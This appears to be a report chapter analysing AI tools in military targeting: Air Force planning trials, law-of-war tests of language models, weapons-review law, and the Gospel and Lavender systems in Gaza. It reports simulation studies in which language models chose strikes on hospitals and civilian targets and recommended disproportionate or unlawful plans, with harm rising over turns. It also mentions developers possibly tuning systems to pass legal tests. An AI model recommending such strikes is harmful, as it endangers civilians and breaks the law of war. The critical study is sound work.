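DASH 2, in July 2025, covered what the Air Force calls "match effectors", or choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six company teams and one military team took part. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official release, reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A person would need almost 17 hours to review 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each.

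Henley describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance but gives no figure for the humans. She reports that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. It is encouraging that developers can fix a tool so quickly, but the result also means that one overlooked detail had made at least a fifth of its recommendations invalid.

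Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more guarded. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds and people produced three in 16 minutes, but the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that might propose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud that would blind it. The software in this example lacked a rule about weather; it did not invent anything, although the headline calls such errors hallucinations. Developers can add the rule once someone who knows how that weapon's sensor behaves in cloud notices the gap.

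During DASH 3 in September 2025, the tools had to produce complete courses of action, including the refuelling, jamming and cyber support that an attack might need. DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, reported that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human staffs' plans. The staffs typically took around 19 minutes, while the software took less than one.

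The gap between 97 and 48 per cent is large, but it compares the best of several tools with people in general. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind either percentage. The number of plans matters because 29 good plans out of 30 would round to 97 per cent, and a tool with that record could easily have a true success rate of only 85 per cent.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, volunteered several more reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from unclassified approximations instead of the data they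 knew. Unlike the best software, people forgot parts of the briefing pack, which ran to about 20 pages. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had also reworked the whole pack beforehand, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to redo this work whenever the data changed.

The result is still useful, because a new war would also give tired people unfamiliar problems, and software that retains every missile's range has an advantage there. But the experiment shows little about how the tool would compare with an experienced staff doing familiar work, and it doesn't establish that developers have fixed the cloud problem. According to DVIDS, the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers fed in effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ashley Nguyen, a first lieutenant who took part,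 made a more modest claim than 97 per cent, describing some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

### What "viable" leaves out

The Air Force has not published a definition of "viable". Ohlund said that the DASH 3 tools considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. He did not mention law or harm to civilians. "Risk" might include risk to civilians, but after DASH 2 he had listed it beside the gain and loss of opportunities and materiel, which suggests he meant risk to the mission and the force. Some of the problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base, involved no attack, so questions of law or harm to civilians would not have come up.

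In the example of the launcher beside the clinic, a plan to drop the large bomb could have enough fuel, a workable route and the right timing, and a battle manager could fairly mark it as viable. It might still be unlawful, because the smaller munition would be enough or because the expected harm to the patients is excessive. The 97 per cent is therefore best read as the share of plans that a force could carry out. How many of those plans would be lawful is unknown, both for the 97 per cent and for the human staffs' 48 per cent.

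### One step out of thirteen

Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Transformational Model, the Air Force's breakdown of how a staff arrives at an executable plan. Suppose that software performed all 13, that each step came out right 97 per cent of the time, and that errors in one step had no connection with errors in another. The chance that the whole plan was right would be

0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67

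or about 67 per cent. One plan in three would contain a mistake somewhere. For the whole plan to be right 97 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time.

This calculation is an illustration and a poor forecast. Applied to people, at 48 per cent a step, it gives about one sound plan in 14,000, and air forces plainly do better than that. They do so partly because DASH 3 was unusually difficult for people, and partly because human planners don't work in isolated steps. An officer arranging the tankers can notice that the route makes no sense and ask about it. Linked software could include similar checks, but somebody has to build them and show that they catch errors. Errors may also be connected. If every step uses the same wrong fuel figure, the mistakes are concentrated in the same plans and more of the others have no errors, but a later step that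 relies on that figure won't catch the mistake.

The Air Force began linking steps in May 2026, in a two-week experiment called MASH. Six company teams and a military team built tools for three functions, and each simulation ran three tools from different teams in one workflow. An "orchestrator", software written by the Air Force Research Laboratory, passed data between them. If each step were right 97 per cent of the time and errors were independent, all three would be right about 91 per cent of the time. MASH could have measured the actual rate, but the Air Force has not published one. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in July that analysis of the data was "ongoing" and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

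The best-known figure from MASH comes from one captain, Adam Sochia, who said his team used the tool to complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. But the team had also had a week's practice, and the developers had been changing the tools in response to complaints, so it is unclear from his account how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from what the team had learned.

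The two public accounts also differ on what the first of the three tools does. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* says it recommends actions that can be taken against a target. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools first identify and categorise "potential entities". The difference matters legally because a tool that recommends actions relies on somebody having already established what the target is, while a tool that categorises entities helps to establish it, and its errors could start the kill chain against a civilian vehicle.

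The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) includes a caption dating a further DASH event to July 2026, which the Air Force reported on in September. A Space Force member led the crew, and the tools again recommended actions against targets and generated plans. Henley's release gives no figures for speed or errors, but it reports that the scenarios included real-time changes to the rules of engagement, the closest any of these accounts comes to addressing law. It would be useful to know how many plans still followed the old rules a minute after a change. That figure will be needed fairly soon, because officials want to move tools that pass these trials onto the classified networks crews would use in a war.

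### Testing language models on the law of targeting

Outside the armed forces, a few researchers have tested how language models handle the law. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through simulated crises. In each run, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets such as an airbase, five on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or a power station, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall did 90 runs, ten for each model in each of three regional settings.

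| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian-target strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | about 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | about 1 in 3 | 1.50 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | about 2 in 3 | 3.47 | 17.4 |

A run offered at most 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so even Llama 3.1 used little more than one in a hundred on a civilian target. That is still far too many, because the law never permits such strikes. The differences between models are less certain than they look in the table, since only the gap in civilian strikes between Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 was statistically reliable. The number of dual-use strikes did not differ reliably between models. These strikes are not necessarily unlawful, because the law has no dual-use category, and whether a bridge, for example, is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time.

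Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, taken from three historical attacks on similar places. The average expected death toll for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that asks a model a single question would miss this increase, which matters because staff may use a planning assistant for days.

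Drinkall acknowledges most of the study's weaknesses. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which invites models to choose them. No human players took part for comparison. The models played national leaders, which is a different job from helping a targeting cell choose between two munitions. The results are good evidence that models with general safety training will sometimes pick a plainly unlawful target when the menu offers one, but weak evidence of how often a military product would do so.

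GPT-4o did much better in a written test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which put 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, with 95.4 per cent. One sample question describes an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and asks for the main constraint. The right answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. A model can pick that answer without being able to judge whether 15 casualties would be excessive in a given case, which is what commanders find difficult. Another sample question concerns the paperwork for a senior officer's financial disclosure. A high score shows that a model has learned the rules, but GPT-4o's behaviour in Drinkall's simulations shows that this does little to guarantee the model will follow them.

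These models are old by the standards of late 2026. The only public test of this kind that appears to cover models released in 2026 is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It turned 136 episodes from real conflicts since 1945 into anonymous scenarios, many with a legal trap such as human shields or a military post beside a protected building, and asked nine models for a plan. Claude Opus 4.6's recommendations complied with 92 per cent of the legal constraints it faced, GPT-5.4 Pro's with 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's with 85 per cent. Across all nine models, disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent.

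These figures come from hard cases, so they do not show the share of unlawful plans in ordinary use. The scores also call for caution because three of the nine models under test did the marking, by majority vote, using checklists that military lawyers wrote. The lawyers had to reduce proportionality to a checklist, so a model scores well on that point if it agrees with their list. The paper also dates its tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro until March, so there is some doubt about which version Li and colleagues tested.

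The results on small models are the most useful for anyone reviewing a system. Developers often compress a model to fit on a laptop or a vehicle by storing its internal numbers less precisely. A small Llama model complied with 31 per cent of the constraints before compression and 7.5 per cent after the heaviest compression. Compliance fell almost as much in two other small models. If a force tested the full model at headquarters and sent a compressed copy to the front, it would, for legal purposes, have tested a different system from the one it sent.

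Results also varied by setting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's plans fell from 0.94 in open country to 0.80 in cities, where most of the civilians are. The three commercial models also refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, though Li and colleagues judged the violence comparable. A reviewer who tested only Eastern European cases would not discover that the assistant might refuse requests in the Middle East.

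### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state conducts its own review and the treaty doesn't require it to publish the result. Only a minority of the parties have disclosed a regular review procedure. The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, reviews its weapons under its own policy, and its Directive 3000.09 adds further checks for autonomous weapons.

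A lawyer reviewing a new bomb mainly asks whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering and whether troops can aim it at a military objective. Test-range data largely answer the last question, because a guided bomb that lands within five metres of its aim point on the range will usually do about as well elsewhere. Range tests are much less useful for reviewing software whose output depends on stock records, maps and the wording of an order.

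Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review weapons covers software that only makes recommendations. Those who think it doesn't argue that a weapon, in the ordinary meaning of the word, harms people or things, while a ranked list on a screen harms nobody until a person acts on it. Armies have never put binoculars, maps or spreadsheets through weapons review, although officers use all three to plan attacks. The bomb that the software recommends has presumably passed its own review. The person who approves the strike must still apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to that particular attack, and no advance review can do this for her. A duty that covered every part of Maven, including budgets, would also overwhelm a small legal office.

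The argument for coverage starts with "means or method", which must add something to "weapon". In its 1987 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) read methods and means to include the way forces use weapons. Software that assigns munitions to targets and determines which options a commander sees strongly influences that use. The article's purpose also supports coverage, because its drafters wanted states to find legal problems before combat, and some faults in this software are almost impossible to find during combat. Unlike binoculars, the software can hide options from a commander. If it discards the small munitions, the commander can't correct the error by thinking harder about Article 57.

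The wording and purpose of the legal review requirement favor covering such software, but without a limit the requirement would also cover spreadsheets. One sensible limit is to review software only if a fault in it could change what a force attacks, or what it attacks with, in a way that the person approving the strike would be unlikely to notice. That would include Maven's asset recommender but not its budget tools. States have not agreed on this test or any other, and no international court has settled the question.

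The dispute matters less when the software's output goes straight to a weapon without a human decision in between, because it is then hard to deny that the software is part of the weapon system. Even a state that rejects the broad reading must do everything feasible to verify its targets, and it would struggle to show that it had done so with a tool whose error rate it never measured. A force that wants to stay within the law therefore has good reason to review recommendation software whichever reading is correct.

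### When a change calls for another review

Unlike a bomb, software may change within months of passing review. The Pentagon aims to field new commercial AI models within 30 days of release, which could mean several new models a year in one product. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews says that states should also review weapons they modify after an earlier approval. The guide does not bind states, and taken literally it would require a legal review of every software patch.

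In DASH 2, one adjustment to an algorithm would have moved validity by 20 percentage points, and in WARBENCH, compression alone removed three-quarters of a small model's legal compliance. The size of a change in the code is therefore a bad guide to its effect. To decide which changes need a new legal review, a force could run a fixed set of test problems after every change and send the system back to the lawyers if its recommendations shift by more than a limit agreed beforehand. It would have to hide the problems from the developers, who might otherwise tune the system to pass them.

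Some changes to a system should go to the lawyers regardless of its test scores. These include a new underlying model, a compressed copy of the existing one, a new source of data, a move from desert to city, and any change to the weight or limit for civilian harm. The lawyers should also review a connection to a new weapon, because the old tests may contain nothing relevant. Tests with guided bombs, for example, don't cover the possibility that a jammer aimed at a headquarters might also cut off an ambulance service. A change in who sees the output should prompt a review too. If recommendations used to go to an analyst for checking and now go directly to the commander, the system has lost a safeguard even though the software is identical.

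The "plug-and-play" design that the Air Force praised after MASH makes testing and review harder. If each of seven teams offered a tool for each of three functions, and every workflow drew on three different teams, there would be 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible workflows. Approving one would give little assurance about another in which the second tool receives "vehicle, probable launcher" from the first and drops the word "probable". A reviewer could approve only named combinations, which gives up some flexibility, or set strict rules for what each tool must pass on, including its uncertainty, and test whether the tools follow them.

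### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer should first ask for the test cases, with the marks and the reasons for them. A percentage is of little use without the definition of "viable", the number of separate problems, and the scores of every version tested, not just the best. The number of problems matters more than the number of answers. DASH 2 produced thousands of solutions, but to only about 20 problems. Even if a tool had made no serious error on any of the 20, its true rate of serious error per problem could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent, at the same confidence, would take about 300 different problems without a serious error, and those problems would have to resemble the war in which the force will use the tool.

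Some test problems should contain planted legal errors. The testers might put a clinic beside a launcher and leave it off one of the maps, enter a wrong stock figure so that small munitions appear to be unavailable, or change the rules of engagement halfway through. At least a few problems should have no lawful attack option, to test whether the software ever recommends leaving the target alone. The reviewer should then read the failures one by one, since a 3 per cent failure rate in a summary could mean plans that run short of fuel or plans that hit a hospital.

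The file should also contain:

- the weights and limits the software applies to civilian harm, the name of whoever set them, and a list of those who can change them;
- a record of the options it discarded and the rule that removed each one;
- the exact model version, including any compression, and every sensor, database and weapon it connects to;
- results for the whole workflow on the data and networks that crews will actually use, with real weather;
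- the conditions outside which the approval lapses, such as a different region or type of target.

Researchers have begun to propose standard forms for this kind of record. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites a work with a "system card" template for defence. A common form would help, but a supplier can fill one in without having run the tests.

Finally, the reviewer needs test results for people using the tool, because a tool that only makes recommendations causes harm when people act on them. Experienced staff should work on familiar problems at wartime pace, one group with the software and one without. Testers should count the planted errors each group fails to catch. People tend to accept a machine's output too readily, so a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time could still make staff worse at catching the 3 per cent it gets wrong. If the group with the software approves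 more strikes on the unmapped clinic than the group without it, the reviewer should withhold approval, even if the software speeds up planning.

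## Deciding what may be attacked

Before anyone chooses a munition or weighs the harm to bystanders, someone has to establish that the law allows an attack on the particular vehicle, building or person. Software can now help with all of this work, from labelling the first image to assembling the file an officer uses to decide.

### From a detection to a target

In the wooded valley, a drone's camera picks up a long vehicle beside the farm track, and recognition software labels it "rocket launcher, 0.87". The label describes only the vehicle's shape, which a decoy shares and a lorry loaded with pipes can share from some angles.

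The next step is to merge the image with other sources. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palantir product, MetaConstellation, that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Palantir says it can also alert users when events match a rule they have written. If a radar traced a rocket to the same farm track four minutes earlier, the case against the vehicle is much stronger, because staff have evidence of what it did as well as what it looks like.

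Shape is little help in identifying fighters, since many wear no uniform. Software can instead infer who people are from patterns of behaviour. In the invented strike that Airwars describes, the man who scores seven out of ten has phoned members of the enemy force six times in two weeks and passed near their base three times. About a fifth of his Instagram followers belong to that force. The same could be true of a soldier's brother or a man who delivers bread to the base. Later in the story, a drone's software labels four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. The law has no such category, and most men of that age in most wars are civilians.

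Nomination puts the vehicle or person on a list of proposed targets, with a file of evidence. In validation, someone with authority checks the file against the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, then accepts or rejects the target. A force can nominate targets liberally if it validates them strictly. Problems arise when software multiplies the nominations but the number of people validating them stays the same.

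### The legal test for things and for people

Under Article 52, an object may be attacked only if it contributes to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A launcher contributes by its nature, so identifying it correctly largely settles whether it may be attacked. A farmhouse can contribute only through its location, use or intended use, none of which a camera can determine from an image of the roof. Recognition software is therefore most useful for objects like launchers, whose legal status is already easier to decide.

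In a war against an armed group, a person can become a lawful target either by belonging to the group's fighting forces or by taking a direct part in hostilities as a civilian. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause military harm to one side, or death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly. Its objective purpose must also be to help one side against the other, whatever the person's private motives. A civilian who spots targets for a launcher's crew is taking a direct part, but one who bakes the crew's bread is not.

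States dispute parts of this guidance, which doesn't bind them. The ICRC counts someone as a member of an armed group only if his continuing function is to fight. The United States takes a broader view of membership, which can include people who don't fight. Whoever trains the software has to label the training data according to one view or the other. A system trained on everyone who belongs to the organisation may mark its accountant, whom the ICRC would treat as a civilian.

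The duty to verify and the presumption of civilian status bind whoever goes on to attack a nominated person. Nominating someone is not an attack, so a mistaken nomination does not by itself breach these rules. When Britain ratified the treaty, it said the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the available information has been assessed. Israel is not a party, but its Supreme Court held in 2006 that the army needs thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of a civilian it suspects of taking part in hostilities, and must verify carefully when in doubt. None of these authorities expresses the required certainty as a percentage.

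### Why a confidence score doesn't settle legal doubt

One objection to supplying the missing percentage, for example by treating any score above 0.85 as free of doubt, is that the score may not be a probability. A program can return 0.87 for images that it labels correctly only 60 per cent of the time. Testers can find this out only by comparing scores with outcomes in conditions like those of the war.

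A score may reliably measure how closely someone's phone records resemble those of known members, but the legal test is membership or conduct. The score also doesn't show what evidence is missing. Two people may both score 0.87, one after months of surveillance and the other because of a borrowed phone. If an analyst could resolve the second case by listening to one recorded call, that check is feasible and the attacker has to make it, whatever the score.

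The best counterargument is that human judgement has the same defects and they are harder to detect. An analyst who is "fairly sure" may be right two times in three, but nobody may have counted, while a score can at least be tested. This is a good reason to record scores and use them to decide which cases need more work, but it doesn't make a threshold that an engineer or commander chose a legal standard of proof.

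### Screening 100,000 people

A score is particularly misleading when software searches a large population for a small number of fighters. Suppose it screens 100,000 people, of whom 2 per cent are fighters, and that it finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the civilians.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the population | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
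| Flagged | 1,800 | 980 | 2,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |

Of the 2,780 people flagged, 980 (35 per cent) are civilians. The seller could truthfully say that the software classifies 98.8 per cent of people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 98 per cent correctly.

Civilians make up a large share of the people flagged because there are 49 of them for every fighter, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If 20 per cent of the people screened were fighters, the same software would flag 18,000 fighters and 800 civilians, and only 4 per cent of those flagged would be civilians. A good result from a test around enemy bases is therefore a poor guide to how the software will perform in a city. To reduce the civilians' share to 5 per cent in the original population, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about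 0.1 per cent.

Lowering the threshold raises the share of civilians on the list. Suppose a lower setting finds 95 per cent of the fighters but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. The list grows from 2,780 names to 6,800, adding 100 fighters and 3,920 civilians, and 72 per cent of the people on it are now civilians. An officer who sees only the totals may mistake this growth for progress.

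### The Gospel: choosing buildings

The best-documented use of such systems is in Gaza, where Israel has used the Gospel to nominate structures as targets and, according to journalists' sources, Lavender to nominate people. Most of the detail comes from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call.

+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, from November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. It cited an earlier interview in which Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based targeting centre produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in the 2021 war.

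The sources said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. One, who had worked in the targeting centre, said staff followed a checklist and felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Each file on a home gave the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. Under a general directive called "Collateral Damage 5", the army could strike any target whose file gave a figure of five or fewer. The sources said that in one case commanders knowingly approved killing hundreds of civilians in an attempt to kill one senior Hamas commander.

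The files covered more than rocket launchers and tunnels. By the army's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that +972 says includes high-rises, universities and banks. One source said the staff looked for towers where they could attribute half a floor to Hamas, and several said the attacks were meant to put pressure on civilians. The air force's chief of staff said every one of these attacks had a legitimate military target.

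If Hamas ran operations from an office in a tower, that use could make the office a military objective. But Article 52 also requires that an attack offer a military advantage, and pressure on civilian opinion does not count as one, so a link to Hamas satisfies at most half of the test. One former official told +972 that every building in Gaza has some connection to Hamas. If so, software that searches for connections can nominate the whole city, and people have to limit the targets by judging whether each attack would offer a military advantage.

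A family home does not become a military objective just because a fighter sleeps there. The lawful target is the fighter, so the attacker has to verify that he is at home. Amnesty International investigated a strike on 10 October 2023 that killed 40 people in an apartment building, and found that a Hamas member lived there but was out. +972 does not say that the Gospel nominated this building.

The army says the Gospel improves intelligence and produces targets quickly, with great damage to the enemy and little to non-combatants. Critics cited in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) call the system unproven at best. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 15,000 targets the Gospel nominated, so outsiders cannot judge either account from the number of strikes.

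### Lavender: choosing people

In *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), six intelligence officers who had served in the war described a program that rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Commanders used to reserve attacks on private homes for senior figures, whom analysts investigated one at a time. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, and the officers said it turned to software because it did not know who the junior members were.

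Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that Lavender probably uses "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, developers give the program data on people the army already believes are militants and on a much larger, unlabelled population. The program finds what distinguishes the first group, then scores everyone else on how closely they match. Human Rights Watch inferred this from a 2023 presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, about a tool that Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or shares its technology.

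A book by the unit's commander lists suspicious features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The last two may help identify militants in peacetime. By late November 2023, however, the United Nations estimated that 1.7 million people in Gaza had been displaced, about three-quarters of the population, and one of Abraham's sources said people changed phones all the time. If the program still used those two features, the war was making civilians look more like militants.

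The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this account, and the IDF's reply to the Guardian is the fullest statement of their position.

| | What sources told Abraham | What the IDF replied | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A program that scores people as likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence; no AI system predicts who is a terrorist | Whether the database includes or feeds the scoring tool |
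| Number flagged | Up to 37,000, most of them junior | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack | How many of those flagged the army attacked |
| Errors | About 10 per cent of those flagged | No figure | What the checkers counted as an error |
| Review | About 20 seconds, mainly to check that the target was male | Analysts must examine each target independently | How often analysts did so |
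| Permitted civilian deaths | 15 or 20 for a junior member, over 100 for some commanders | A separate assessment for each strike | The orders in force at the time |

In the two accounts of the review, the IDF describe what their directives require, and the officers describe what they did. Both accounts can be true if staff ignored the directives or superiors waived them. The denial that any AI system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept, because the Unit 8200 officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had used in 2021. The army may have stopped using it, or may not consider a ranked list a prediction. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

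The 10 per cent figure, like the 35 per cent in the screening example, is a share of the people flagged, not of Gaza's civilians. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people flagged were flagged wrongly, that is about 3,700 people, or roughly one in 600 of the residents who were not militants. So a very low false-alarm rate could still put thousands of people on the list wrongly.

The true error rate may have been higher. The reported figure came from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the threshold kept changing. When the staff ran out of targets, they lowered it, and the program then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate measured at one threshold does not hold at a lower one. Another source said the training data labelled civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". If the checkers used the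 same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified. The totals also fit poorly, since 90 per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, while +972 gives an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members. The gap may reflect Lavender's coverage of Islamic Jihad or a broad definition of membership.

B. defended the program by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do affect judgement, but by B.'s own account, superiors shouted at the staff for more targets and the staff lowered the threshold. Pressure that might have distorted a soldier's decision instead distorted a setting that applied to everyone on the list.

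Another officer said that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. This argument about feasibility would be strong for a launcher about to drive off, but it is weaker for a man at home whom the army could follow for days. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 100 analysts, working eight hours a day, about 23 days. They might have had more urgent work, and half an hour might not be enough. Still, checking whether a voice is male cannot detect a civilian man who has been wrongly flagged, so on the sources' account there was almost no verification.

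RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the systems, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The officers' testimony is still fairly strong evidence about practice in the early weeks, because several gave similar accounts and some were defending what they had done.

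Legal criticism has continued. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who published a paper on Lavender in June 2026, told netzpolitik.org in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that using such software leads to systematic violations. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. This is a fair warning about paperwork, because a file on each target does not prove that attacking it was lawful.

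### Old lists and repeated errors

Target files go out of date, and so do the lists of places that a force must not attack. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the CIA, its staff meant to nominate a Yugoslav arms-procurement office as a target but worked out the wrong location from street addresses. Reviewers missed the mistake because every database they checked still placed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. China has never accepted this explanation.

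A no-strike list contains only what somebody has entered. If a clinic moved into a basement last month and nobody has added it, software that checks the list will find no conflict, and the screen may look the same as for an empty building. Old records also became an issue after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Human Rights Watch found data on Gaza that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake. Its population figures for 620 blocks matched a ten-year-old census.

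The Belgrade databases all contained the same old address, so their agreement confirmed nothing. Software that merges data can create the same false reassurance. A phone's location, an intercepted call and a map of contacts may all point to one man, but all three depend on his being the person who holds the phone. B. told Abraham that a common error arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his brother or somebody else.

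A second check removes far fewer civilians if it repeats the first check's errors. In the screening example, 2,780 people were flagged, 980 of them civilians. A second, fully independent check with the same error rates would keep 1,620 of the fighters and only about 10 of the civilians. But if half the civilians were flagged because of a phone that had changed hands, and the second check tracks the same phone, those 490 people would pass again. The list would then contain about 495 civilians, 23 per cent of the total, and the file would show two sources for each of them. Software that merges reports should record where and when each one originated, and count reports with a common origin only once.

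### Using software to catch human errors

People also make these mistakes without AI, and software could prevent some of them. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list. General John Campbell, the American commander, said that about a minute before firing, the crew had sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had access to the list but did not notice the match. A simple program could have checked the coordinates against the list in well under a second.

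Finding a school or hospital that isn't on any list is harder but seems possible. Giga, a project of UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union, has used machine learning to find unmapped schools in satellite images. A targeting system could run the same kind of search around every proposed target, and also look for ambulances or for children arriving each morning. There is little public evidence that armed forces do this. Maven outlines no-strike zones, but these protect only places that someone has already recorded.

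The closest Israeli example is a map that officers showed to journalists in October 2023. It marked hospitals, mosques and shelters, and used data from more than a million phones to estimate how many people had left each part of northern Gaza. The officers said the map helped them choose actions and weapons. Human Rights Watch objected that phone-mast data are imprecise and that Israel had cut the electricity people needed to charge their phones. If phones had no charge, a crowded district could look empty on the map, which would make an attack more likely.

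Designers can reduce that danger by letting such software add protection but never remove it. If the software detected a possible school, the nomination would stop until a person had looked, but a search that found nothing would not count as evidence that the building was empty. One could check whether a force uses its software this way by comparing the number of targets it withdrew because of a warning with the number the software nominated.

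## Weighing expected harm to civilians

After staff establish that a target is lawful, they still have to decide whether attacking it would harm civilians too much. Software already supplies much of the information for that decision, and as the tools get faster, it becomes tempting to let them make the decision too.

### The rule and the reasonable commander

The proportionality rule, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) of Additional Protocol I, forbids an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects, alone or combined, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Harm can be excessive without being extensive. Two deaths may be excessive if the attack would destroy a single supply lorry, while a much larger number may not be excessive if the attack would stop a missile battery from firing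 on a city. The wording covers only civilian harm, and lawyers disagree about whether harm to wounded enemy fighters should count as well.

The treaty doesn't specify whose expectation matters. The leading answer comes from *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), in which the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted the general who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. In one incident in June 1993, shells hit a crowd at a football match. Half of the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found that the attack, when planned, could clearly have been expected to harm civilians excessively. Military lawyers usually call the person in this test the "reasonable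 military commander".

Under this test, a commander is not making reasonable use of the information she has if she ignores a harm estimate on her screen or accepts one she has good reason to think is wrong. For a criminal conviction, according to the ICTY, prosecutors must also prove that the attacker acted wilfully, knowing of circumstances that made excessive casualties likely. An officer misled by a faulty tool may therefore have committed no crime, even if the attack should not have gone ahead.

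### How staff estimate the harm

The fullest public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which the Pentagon has since replaced with a classified edition. The 2015 edition sets out five questions. Have staff positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack cause? Would that number be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

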